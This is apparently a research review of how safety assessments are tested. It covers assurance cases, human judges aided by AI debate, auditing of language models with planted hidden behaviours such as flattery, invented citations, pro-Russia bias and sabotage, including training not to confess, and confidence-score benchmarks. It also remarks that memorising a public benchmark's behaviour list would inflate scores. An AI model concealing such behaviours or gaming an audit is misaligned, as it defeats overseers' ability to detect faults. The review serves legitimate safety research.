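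The 2019 paper also has a before-and-after comparison. QNX prepared assurance cases for its operating system in six of the years from 2010 to 2016, each time in both Goal Structuring Notation and a Bayesian network, and auditors accepted them. For the 2018 certification, its engineers recorded every doubt they could think of and tried to eliminate each one. They found more than twenty problems that the earlier assurance cases had missed, and thirteen of their requests for time to fix problems went to the certification body. A practitioner told Diemert and colleagues a very similar story, about an organisation that found some 25 problems when it first searched for defeaters. Both accounts may describe the same case, so it would be a mistake to count them as two independent successes.

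Hobbs says audits could have found all the problems he describes without the new technique, but hadn't. For example, programmers had to publish the results of an automated code check with every change they submitted for review. They said yes when asked whether they followed this process, but when asked whether they could think of a time they hadn't, some said they didn't always publish new results when they changed code after a review and resubmitted it. Hobbs attributes much of the improvement to this change of question.

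That explanation would take little work to test. Experimenters could pick processes in which records already show some lapses, randomly assign half of the engineers to answer the usual question and half the inverted one, and count how many of the lapses each group reports. They should also count reports of lapses that never happened, since asking for doubts may produce false ones. If the inverted question performed better, that would support adding it to an ordinary audit, which would take far less work than rewriting the whole safety case.

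An experiment from intelligence analysis shows why such explanations need testing. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses is a technique meant to reduce confirmation bias by setting out hypotheses and evidence in a matrix. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues tested different layouts on 161 people. Those who saw hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns were significantly less likely to show the bias. The technique prescribes the opposite layout, which did not bring the same benefit.

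### Models, text and three ways to look for hazards

Safety standards run to hundreds of pages, and some researchers have proposed diagrams, called models, to help engineers understand what the standards require. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs with Models* (de la Vara, Marín et al., 2017) compared such diagrams with the original text. The researchers randomly divided 16 third-year computer science students in Madrid into four groups.

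| Group | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aviation standard as a diagram | Railway standard as text |
| 2 | Railway standard as a diagram | Aviation standard as text |
| 3 | Aviation standard as text | Railway standard as a diagram |
| 4 | Railway standard as text | Aviation standard as a diagram |

This crossover balances the effects of practice and of any difference in difficulty between the standards, either of which could distort the comparison. If the railway standard is harder, that counts against text in groups 1 and 4 and against diagrams in groups 2 and 3. If students improve with practice, that helps text in groups 1 and 2 and diagrams in groups 3 and 4. Using a different standard for each task also keeps students from remembering the answers.

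Each task had seven questions, and answering them all correctly required identifying 11 requirements. The score, which combined precision and recall, was 17% higher on average with diagrams, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). The score per minute was 15% higher, also not significantly. In the researchers' earlier pilot study, it had been 24% lower with diagrams. They suspect the pilot's design was at fault, and had since changed it. With so few students, chance could also explain much of the reversal. If the true difference is 17%, a trial would need roughly 45 students to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

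de la Vara and colleagues also asked for opinions. Seven of the 16 students disagreed that the diagrams were easy to understand, even though the group scored higher with them. In earlier studies, experts had mostly agreed that such diagrams were easy to understand. Opinion and performance can evidently differ in either direction. The score itself measures comprehension of a two-page excerpt, so even a significant result would leave open whether engineers who use diagrams judge a system's safety more accurately.

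*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared three techniques for finding hazards. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it, while failure modes and effects analysis traces the effects of each component's failure. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for control actions that would be unsafe even if no component failed. Twenty-one bachelor's and master's students applied the techniques to a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and a collision avoidance system.

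The techniques differed significantly in effectiveness and efficiency, but not in how easy the students found them to understand and use. Students identified more software safety requirements with STPA but took longer. The older techniques might do better in a comparison that allowed equal time, since a team might be able to carry out both in the time STPA takes and combine the results. A longer list of requirements also doesn't necessarily make a system safer. Planting a few serious hazards in each design would show whether the additional requirements include the important ones.

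### Human judges with AI assistance

Researchers have used similar experiments to study how people can judge answers from an AI system that knows more than they do. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. In a consultancy, one system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In direct answering, the judge has no help. The experimenters use questions with known answers, so they can score every verdict.

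Early experiments with human judges gave conflicting results. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that people did about equally well with and without the debaters' arguments. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used longer exchanges about stories that the judges could not read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter.

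In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate similar questions. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% with no help. The unaided judges had to answer questions about a story they hadn't read, so the 28-point gain combines the effects of debating and of learning anything about the story. Consultancy is a better baseline for measuring the effect of debating because it also gives judges information.

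*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, using weaker language models in place of human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. Debate also beat direct answering on tasks where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on other tasks. Whether debate appears to help on every task or only on some therefore depends on which alternative it is compared with.

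Random assignment makes the consultant in these consultancies wrong half the time, which can also decide the result. Suppose there are two possible answers, and judges accept the consultant's answer 90% of the time when it is right and reject it 50% of the time when it is wrong. Suppose also that judges are right after 80% of debates, whichever answer the AI would have given by itself.

| How often the AI is right | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy | Correct if the judge always accepts the AI's answer |
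|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| 75% | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 90% | 80% | 86% | 90% |

Of the three methods, debate does best when the AI is right half the time and worst when it is right 90% of the time. The ranking at 90% can reverse if some errors are worse than others. At that accuracy, judges act on the AI's mistakes in 2% of cases after a debate, 5% after a consultancy and 10% if they always accept its answer, so debate has the lowest expected loss if acting on a mistake is more than three times as bad as overruling a correct answer. Kenton and colleagues also tested systems that chose which answer to argue for. Wrong answers convinced the judges less often in debate than in consultancy, which is the more relevant finding for a safety decision.

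Human judges also have prior opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Judges were more accurate and better calibrated after debates than after consultancies, and the gain was larger for those with mainstream views. A trial of assessors could likewise record who already believed the system was safe, because a method that works only on people without a prior opinion would be of little use to a developer's own safety team.

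These debates all used short questions with settled answers. Judging whether a safety argument justifies releasing a system takes longer, and the argument's flaw may be something neither debater mentions. More capable models may also be better at defending wrong answers, so results from 2023 and 2024 models may not hold for later ones.

### Do students and short tasks represent professional assessment?

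Most participants in the safety experiments were students, and all the tasks were small. De la Vara and colleagues defend using students, arguing that recent research found only minor differences between students and practitioners in software experiments, that students resemble novice practitioners, and that experience doesn't clearly help people understand safety standards.

A comparison of methods using students can mislead if one method's advantage over the other changes with experience. Whether professionals find more flaws than students overall matters much less. Suppose students find 30% of planted flaws unaided and 50% with a checklist, while professionals find 70% either way because they already look for everything on it. The result would be correct for students but would mislead a regulator with experienced staff. A method that depends on expert judgement could instead help professionals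 but not students.

Experimenters can check whether a method's advantage differs between students and professionals by including both groups in one trial. If half the participants are professionals, however, detecting a difference between the groups' advantages takes about four times as many people as detecting an average advantage of the same size. Experimenters can avoid needing this larger sample by using students only to find faults in the materials, then running the main trial with the people who would use the method. Graydon recommends choosing participants from all the backgrounds that readers of an assurance argument have, since managers and mechanical engineers may never have learnt the formal logic that software engineers study at university.

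Short tasks can make a method look better or worse than it is. They favour methods that people can learn in an hour, and they leave out the chance to question the designers. But a method that keeps track of thousands of items of evidence will hardly help with a ten-step argument, which an engineer can hold in mind, so a short task can hide its advantage. Habli and colleagues suggest that writing a safety case by hand may also lead engineers to understand their system better. An experiment in which participants only review finished arguments can't show whether a method provides this benefit.

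Habli and colleagues also discuss a template for comparative claims, in which one form of argument gives a group of people more of some benefit than an alternative does. They object that the template omits the type of system and the setting, which researchers can't control in industry because managers are unlikely to pay to assure the same system twice. Laboratory researchers can at least vary the type of system and the length of the argument. If a method's advantage is about the same for arguments of 10, 50 and 200 steps, it is more reasonable to expect it at 500. But if the advantage shrinks as arguments grow, a favourable result from a ten-step exercise is a poor reason to adopt the method for a real safety case.

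## Benchmark tests on AI systems and safety arguments with planted flaws

Experiments with human assessors are slow, and people who have learnt the answers can't take part again. When the assessor is a program, researchers can repeat a test hundreds of times. They still need to know the right answers, so they plant the flaws themselves.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an audit would detect a model that secretly favours one country. It trains a model to do this, then gives auditors that model and an unmodified copy without telling them which is which. The developer can make as many such models as the trial needs, even though dangerous models may be rare in practice.

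The reliability of these tests depends on how well the flaws are planted. *How to train your model organism* (2026) sets three criteria for "model organisms", the usual name for models with planted behaviours. The model must reliably show the behaviour, keep its general abilities, and not reveal the planting through unnatural text or internal activity. Some earlier projects reported only how often the behaviour appeared.

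### AuditBench's models and investigator

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. One of the resulting models flatters its users, another invents citations about AI safety, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some behaviours appear in almost every conversation and others only in particular circumstances.

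The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on transcripts of 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate answers that reveal nothing, while KTO also penalises answers that confess. The combinations give four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

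The automated auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the model under test in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text), it listed up to ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each configuration had 16 runs on each model, which makes 896 runs per configuration.

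Three of the tools change how the investigator draws text from the model. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply, user sampling makes the model write the user's message, and text completion makes it continue text outside any conversation. Each also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once. Petri is a separate automated auditor whose transcripts the investigator can read. Honesty steering alters the model's internal activity to push it towards honest answers.

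| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

These are detection rates only. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the test can't measure how often an investigator would report a fault in a sound model. Nine wrong guesses also aren't penalised if the tenth is right. If a fixed list of ten common faults included three of the 14 behaviours, it would score 21% without any audit, about as much as the investigator with honesty steering. The 13 configurations don't include a baseline of this kind.

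### Most of the gain comes from models trained on documents

Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Each of the four versions contributes 14 models, so the tool's overall average of 58.0% means that it succeeded in only about 31% of runs on transcript-trained models. The other published averages imply that chat alone succeeded in 28% to 31% of runs on transcript-trained models and 40% to 43% on document-trained models. Scaffolded text completion therefore added more than 40 percentage points on document-trained models and at most 4 on transcript-trained models.

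| Share of models trained on documents | Scaffolded text completion | Chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31% | 28–31% |
| 10% | 37% | 29–32% |
| 25% | 45% | 32–33% |
| 50% (AuditBench) | 58% | 35.5% |
| 100% | 85% | 40–43% |

The likely reason is that text completion makes a model produce text like its training data. A document-trained model was trained on thousands of descriptions of its own behaviour, and outside a conversation it tends to produce another. A harmful tendency that arose by accident in ordinary training would probably come with no such descriptions, so the 31% may be the better guide to finding such a tendency.

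Some tools help or hurt depending on the mix of models tested. The five tools that read or alter the model's internal activity raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with SFT. They lowered it on models with KTO, by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 for transcript-trained ones. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone on transcript-trained models with KTO, the hardest group, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A researcher who had tested only the easiest group would have recommended tools that make audits of the hardest group worse.

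### Evidence that the investigator does not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator, by asking a language model whether each tool's output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the investigator. The researchers call this difference the tool-to-agent gap.

One cause is that investigators with unscaffolded text completion did not use it at all in two thirds of runs. They succeeded only about 15% of the time on document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed.

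Tools can also distract investigators. Those who read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to pursue Petri's suggestions, such as self-preservation. This helped with the model that agrees with users even when they are wrong, which they identified in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But they identified the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. Honesty steering often made models claim faults they didn't have, which led investigators to follow false leads.

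Investigators sometimes saw the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one model becomes drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this change, but investigators mistook it for flattery. A judge who already knows what the behaviour is can recognise evidence for it much more easily, so tests of a tool's output alone tend to overstate how much the tool will help.

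The gap depends on the investigator as well as the tool. A more capable model than Haiku 4.5 might think of varied prompts without a helper, which would shrink the advantage of scaffolding. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that this may happen. A team choosing tools should therefore repeat the comparison with the investigator it plans to use.

### Independent cases, tuning and computing budget

AuditBench has 896 runs on 56 models, with four models for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Results cluster by both model and behaviour, so the number of independent cases depends on the claim. Petri scored 4.6 points lower than chat alone. If all 896 runs were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would run from −9.0 to −0.2, and Petri would appear to be harmful. For a claim about hidden behaviours in general, however, there are only 14 independent cases, one for each behaviour. Petri gained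 37.5 points on deference to users and lost 36 on animal welfare. Even if its effect were the same on each of the other 12 behaviours, the interval would run from about −13 to +4.

The 22.5-point lead of scaffolded text completion is much more secure, since it would remain significant unless the gains varied across behaviours with a standard deviation above 39 points. But a claim about hidden behaviours that arise in other ways would rest on a sample of two planting methods, and the tool worked well with only one of them.

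The averages also include 12 models that the researchers used to develop the tools. These are the SFT versions of six behaviours, including the animal-welfare and deferring behaviours. The results for each of those two cover 64 runs, 16 on each of the four versions, so the development models were included in the final test. The 12 models make up 21% of the benchmark, so a 10-point gain on them from tuning would raise a tool's average by about 2 points. Tuning can't explain the whole lead of scaffolded text completion, because that would require a gain of 105 points on those 12 models. The tool also did nearly as well on document-trained models with KTO, none of which the researchers used for tuning.

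The budgets were unequal because the limit of 25,000 tokens covers what the investigator writes but not what its tools return. One call to a scaffolded tool can return 100 answers, while an investigator with chat alone gets one answer per message. More computing does not guarantee a better result, since Petri held about 318 conversations with each model and its transcripts lowered the score. Still, AuditBench can't show whether the best tools did better because of their unusual way of drawing text from the model or simply because they used more prompts.

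| Way of drawing text from the model | One prompt at a time | 20 or 100 prompts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% | Not tested |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% | 51.6–58.0% |

The missing configuration would have a helper model write 100 ordinary questions. The unusual ways of drawing out text would add almost nothing if this configuration scored about 55%, but would be essential if it scored 36%.

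Sheshadri and colleagues also found that 11.2% of the training pairs for their first KTO models mistakenly had a user's message in place of the model's answer. The models learnt to continue past the end of their answers and invent the user's reply, which happened in about a fifth of the transcripts the researchers sampled. An auditor could have used this to tell an altered model from a normal one without finding the planted behaviour. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and reran all the experiments. When they announced the benchmark in March 2026, apparently before the correction, they reported about 37% for chat alone, and scaffolded text completion and user sampling were already the two best tools.

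### Blind exercises and later auditing tests

AuditBench grew out of exercises with human auditors. In 2025, Anthropic had four teams investigate a model without telling them that its hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Three teams found the objective. A blind exercise like this shows what skilled people can do with realistic tools, but four teams are too few to compare methods.

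*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing on harmless models as well as saboteurs. A person working with an automated auditor examined five models using the methods that Anthropic applies before release. They identified all three models that would sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. With so few models, the true miss rate could be as high as 63% and the false-alarm rate 78%. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so the exercise sets a minimum standard for audits.

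Another way to allow for sound models is to let the auditor report that it found nothing. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) uses an automated auditor that reads a model's answers to a set of questions and may conclude that the model has no hidden behaviour. But the auditor is also instructed to commit to the most likely behaviour even when the evidence is weak, which probably raises both detections and false alarms. To compare two auditors fairly, researchers would need to give both the same instruction or score them at several levels of caution.

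*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that needs a sound model for comparison. An auditor trains a small part of a model, typically 3–25% of the adjustable parameters, on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form tends to pick it up faster than one that doesn't. The researchers built five models with hidden behaviours and five controls, and found that ten standard attacks drew out the behaviour equally often from both groups. Their method distinguished the two models in all five pairs. It also distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, although the researchers had first selected models that clearly showed their behaviour.

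These results aren't comparable with AuditBench's percentages, because this method requires an auditor to suspect a behaviour before collecting hundreds of examples of it, while AuditBench's investigator starts with no suspicion. A combined trial could use this method to test an investigator's ten guesses and count how many wrong ones it eliminates. Kane and colleagues note that they did not compare their method with alternatives in a realistic audit.

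How well honesty steering works depends heavily on how it is implemented. A later paper, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), reports that a rebuilt version found 83–91% of the behaviours in AuditBench's document-trained models, against 35–39% for the original version and 42–44% with no steering. New example data and a different way of applying the steering turned it from harmful to very helpful. AuditBench's 22.3% is therefore a fair score for one implementation but a poor guide to the approach. The rebuilt version's score is also a limited guide, because it comes only from the half of the benchmark that is easier to audit. Scaffolded text completion does about as well on that half and added little on the other.

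### Language models as reviewers of safety arguments

Assurance cases can run to hundreds of pages, so researchers have also asked whether language models can review them. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash published assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. The models reviewed each case against four criteria from the Goal Structuring Notation standard: whether a reader can follow the argument, its structure is correct, it is complete and unambiguous, and its premises are enough to support its conclusion. The models described the problems, suggested corrections and gave a grade from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed).

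Yu and colleagues scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models sometimes invented problems or wrote comments too general to be useful, and the researchers concluded that human reviewers are still necessary. These scores can rank the four models' reviews, but a coherent and informative review can still miss the one flaw that makes a system dangerous. Measuring how often the models miss such flaws would require assurance cases with known flaws, and a human reviewer or a checklist as the baseline. All four models are also well behind current ones.

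Ground truth is similarly hard to establish in tests of how well language models find defeaters. Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, reported that language models found both known and new defeaters for two systems. Experts had listed the known defeaters beforehand, so recall can be measured against that list. Precision depends on someone judging whether each new defeater is a real problem.

Khakzad Shahandashti (2024), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*, scored GPT-4 Turbo's defeaters partly by how closely their wording matched that of known ones and partly by how reasonable they were. Similar wording is a risky measure of correctness, since "The sensor was tested in rain" and "The sensor was not tested in rain" differ by one word but mean opposite things. A real problem that the experts had overlooked would also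 score badly on similarity, because nothing on their list would resemble it.

Human judgement is not a reliable standard either. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports that two safety experts showed little agreement when they reviewed an earlier set of generated defeaters. It proposes a program that rates defeaters automatically, and tries it on assurance cases for a car's cruise control and for the Large Hadron Collider. A program that learns from human ratings is consistent, but if the experts disagree about what makes a defeater good, it can only reproduce one expert's view or a compromise. Asking the system's engineers whether each defeater identifies a real gap, as Viger and colleagues did at CERN, is slower but more direct.

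Planted defects avoid these disputes. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) took 112 short texts whose arguments people had already drawn as diagrams. They made 404 faulty diagrams from these by planting one structural defect in each, such as a missing field or a circular chain of support. The reviewer was the language model Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the baseline was a conventional program that checks the structure exactly.

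| | Language model | Conventional program |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, by type | 96–100% | 100% |
| Correct diagrams wrongly rejected | 9.8% | 0% |
| Correct diagrams on which three identical requests gave different verdicts | 6.2% | 0% |
| Typical time per diagram | 2.8 seconds | 0.001 seconds |

If one diagram in ten had a defect, nearly half of the diagrams the language model rejected would be correct. Reporting only the detection rate would have hidden this and made the model look excellent. The conventional program is better on every measure and costs almost nothing to run.

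The comparison covers only defects that can be defined exactly in a program, and the diagrams had at most ten parts. The conventional program would probably have missed all the fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues found in real safety arguments, because none was strictly formal. For such flaws, the alternative to a language model is human review. Bąba and Chudziak propose running exact checks first and using language models only for what the checks can't decide, but they have not yet tested the full combination.

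Bąba and Chudziak's experiment also shows why testers should check the "correct" cases for errors. The original texts lacked some of the labels that the diagrams required, so a program had filled them in mechanically. Of the model's 261 objections to correct diagrams, 218 concerned one of these labels, and most were justified. Bąba and Chudziak excluded these 218 from the false-alarm rate, since including them would have counted mostly justified objections as errors.

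### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. AuditBench's models learnt their behaviours through short, narrow training, which other researchers have found to leave readable traces inside a model, and these may make the flaws easier to find. But the models were also trained not to confess, which may make their flaws harder to find than an accidental bias, which might not be concealed at all.

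Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the method of planting a flaw affects how easily it is found. They used seven training methods to give small language models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, in most cases within 6 percentage points of a reference version. Tools that read the models' internal activity still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how an accidental quirk would arise. It was generally harder still when a new model had learnt the quirk from another model's answers. Researchers who plant flaws may therefore make them easier or harder to find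 through their choice of method, often without knowing it.

Researchers can sometimes obtain ground truth without planting anything. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary models and tested its causes by experiment. One model misread a function with parameters called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. They then asked each of three leading models to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with one of three tools for reading the first model's internal activity. None of the tools improved any model's predictions about these natural behaviours, although tools of these kinds had helped auditors find planted ones.

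The difference in results may not be due to the type of flaw, because the tasks also differed. Predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing why a model behaves as it does, not just what it tends to do, which is enough to find a hidden behaviour. The tools' output usually included both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that the edit would change, but hardly ever identified one as the cause of the other. Running the same prediction task on planted behaviours would show how much of the difference comes from the type of flaw. Kane and colleagues' method did work on two natural behaviours. It distinguished a model that expresses distress in long conversations from two that don't, and it detected another model's habit of claiming to have run code.

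Evidence from hardware design suggests that testing with planted flaws can make a reviewer look better than it is. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests language models as reviewers of circuit designs, found that tests with artificial bugs failed to reveal some of the models' misses, although misses were rare overall. It recommends using real defects where possible and measuring wrong rejections as well as misses.

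The difference in difficulty between planted and natural flaws matters most when someone uses the planted ones to estimate how many natural ones remain. Suppose a reviewer finds eight of ten planted flaws in a safety argument, and four natural ones. If reviewers are equally likely to find either kind, the argument probably contained about five natural flaws, and one remains. If they are half as likely to find a natural flaw, it probably contained about ten, and six remain. Testers can check whether the two kinds are equally easy to find by planting flaws in old arguments whose natural flaws have since come to light, and comparing how often new reviewers find each kind.

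Publishing a benchmark lets other researchers check and extend the results, but it also makes the benchmark less reliable as a test. AuditBench's models, training data and list of behaviours are all public. An investigator that had memorised the list could name ten of the 14 behaviours for every model and score 71%, well above the best tool's 58.0%, without asking a single question. Researchers may also keep the changes that raise their scores on these 56 models, until their tools are good at detecting the traces of the two methods used to plant the behaviours. The organisers could prevent memorisation by testing on new behaviours that they keep private. To expose overfitting to the planting methods, they would also have to plant those behaviours by methods that the tools' developers had never seen.

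## Benchmark tests of confidence scores against simple baselines

Some confidence methods score each model output rather than a whole system or safety argument. If a language model answers 5,000 questions with known answers, researchers have 5,000 cases on which to compare methods. Most of these methods belong to one of four families.

| Family | How it scores an answer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
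| Output probability | Multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to each word it wrote | Access to those probabilities |
| Agreement between samples | Asks the question several times and measures how far the answers agree | Several runs per question |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model how sure it is | Only the text of the reply |
| Trained probe | Uses a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether the answer is right | Access to the internal activity, and labelled examples |

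The simplest confidence score for an image classifier is also an output probability. A function called softmax turns the classifier's raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the largest probability is the confidence score. The best-known agreement method for language models is semantic entropy, which groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. For example, "Sydney" and "It's Sydney" would go in the same group.

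Companies that sell access to a model often withhold its internal probabilities, so customers have to judge confidence by whether answers agree or by asking the model how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a private benchmark for stated confidence, notes that asking works with any model but depends on how accurately the model can assess its own answers.

### Accepting an answer or referring it to a person

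Users usually set a threshold, accept the outputs that score above it, and refer the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of outputs they accept, and selective risk is the error rate among those outputs. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk at every possible coverage.

Suppose a model gives 20 answers and four are wrong. Two methods rank the answers from most to least confident. Method A puts the wrong answers in 11th to 14th place, and method B puts them 5th, 12th, 19th and 20th.

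| Coverage | Answers accepted | Errors accepted with A | Errors accepted with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 (0%) | 1 (10%) |
| 70% | 14 | 4 (29%) | 2 (14%) |
| 90% | 18 | 4 (22%) | 2 (11%) |
| 100% | 20 | 4 (20%) | 4 (20%) |

A is better for a hospital with enough staff to check half the answers, and B is better for a helpdesk that can check only one in ten. If users can choose any coverage, the choice between A and B depends on costs. Suppose each referral costs 1, the person who receives it always answers correctly, and each accepted error costs C. The cheapest way to use A is then to refer ten answers, which costs 10, unless C is so low that accepting everything costs less. Referring two answers with B costs 2 + 2C. B is better when an error costs between one and four times as much as a referral, and A is better above that. Real users would have to set the threshold on other data,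 so their costs would be somewhat higher.

Summary scores can also rank A and B differently on these 20 answers. The area under the ROC curve (ROC area), where higher is better, is 0.63 for A and 0.72 for B. Averaging the selective risk over all coverages gives the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. It is 0.108 for A and 0.112 for B, so A is slightly ahead. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises the AURC for giving too much weight to confident errors, such as the one that B ranks 5th. It proposes dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all outputs instead of the number of accepted outputs. B is ahead again on that score, with 0.070 against 0.085 for A.

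### Softmax and its rivals in image classification

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared confidence scores from four research communities that all aimed to detect a classifier's errors but used different tests and seldom included one another's methods. They trained classifiers on six image collections and tested them on new images from the same source and on three kinds of shift: corrupted images (15 types of corruption at five strengths); unfamiliar varieties of known classes, such as a new breed of ape; and entirely new classes.

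The newer methods included ConfidNet, an extra network that learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true class, and DeepGamblers, which trains a classifier with an option to abstain. Another was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. Jaeger and colleagues also averaged the softmax score over 50 runs, each with random parts of the network switched off. The table shows some of their results for a conventional image network, given as AURC multiplied by 1,000.

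| Test images | Softmax | Softmax averaged over 50 runs | ConfidNet | DeepGamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, same source | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 |
| Wildlife, shifted | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 | 88.8 |
| Everyday objects, same source | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| Everyday objects, unfamiliar varieties | 230 | 217 | 232 | 376 |
| Tissue slides, same source | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 |
| Tissue slides, shifted | 143 | 151 | 132 | 218 |

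No newer method beat the softmax scores across the whole range of tests. ConfidNet halved the AURC on ordinary tissue slides but more than doubled it on wildlife photographs, so testing only on tissue slides would have misled people who work with wildlife photographs. Averaging over 50 runs beat a single run in five of the six rows, but it takes about 50 times as much computation.

The main exceptions were tests on new classes. With a more modern network (a vision transformer), the Mahalanobis distance had an AURC of 124 on digits left out of training, against 147 for softmax (lower is better). But on unfamiliar varieties of everyday objects, it had an AURC of 158, against 70 for softmax. Someone who expects mostly new classes could reasonably choose the Mahalanobis distance.

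Some earlier comparisons may have understated how well the softmax baseline performs because of rounding. Computers usually store softmax probabilities with 32-bit precision, which rounds values extremely close to 1 to exactly 1, so the most confident outputs can no longer be ranked. When Jaeger and colleagues switched the transformer to 64-bit precision on one collection, the ROC area of its softmax score rose from 0.86 to 0.95. A new method with an area of 0.90 would have beaten the softmax score there only because of rounding.

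They also found that comparing ROC areas can mislead when a method changes the classifier. ConfidNet had a higher ROC area than the 50-run average on two collections, but the average made the classifier more accurate. ROC area measures only how well a score separates a classifier's errors from its correct outputs, so it doesn't account for errors a method prevents. AURC reflects both separation and accuracy, and the 50-run average had the better AURC on both collections.

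### Rankings change between language models and tasks

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) similarly compared about 30 methods for language models on eleven tasks. It scored each method by how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as users discard the least confident ones. The score is 0 for a random discard order and 1 for a perfect one. For two open models, the paper grouped results by answer length. The agreement method shown here adds up how strongly each sampled answer implies the others.

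| Answer length in characters | Output probability | Agreement between samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.63 |

Output probability works better for the shortest answers, and agreement between repeated samples works better for the rest. One likely reason is that a long answer can be worded in many ways, so the chosen wording has a low probability even if the content is right. A one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question can't be reworded, and repeated samples add little information. Output probability also takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates it anyway. Vashurin and colleagues complain that many studies leave out this baseline and compare new methods with weaker ones.

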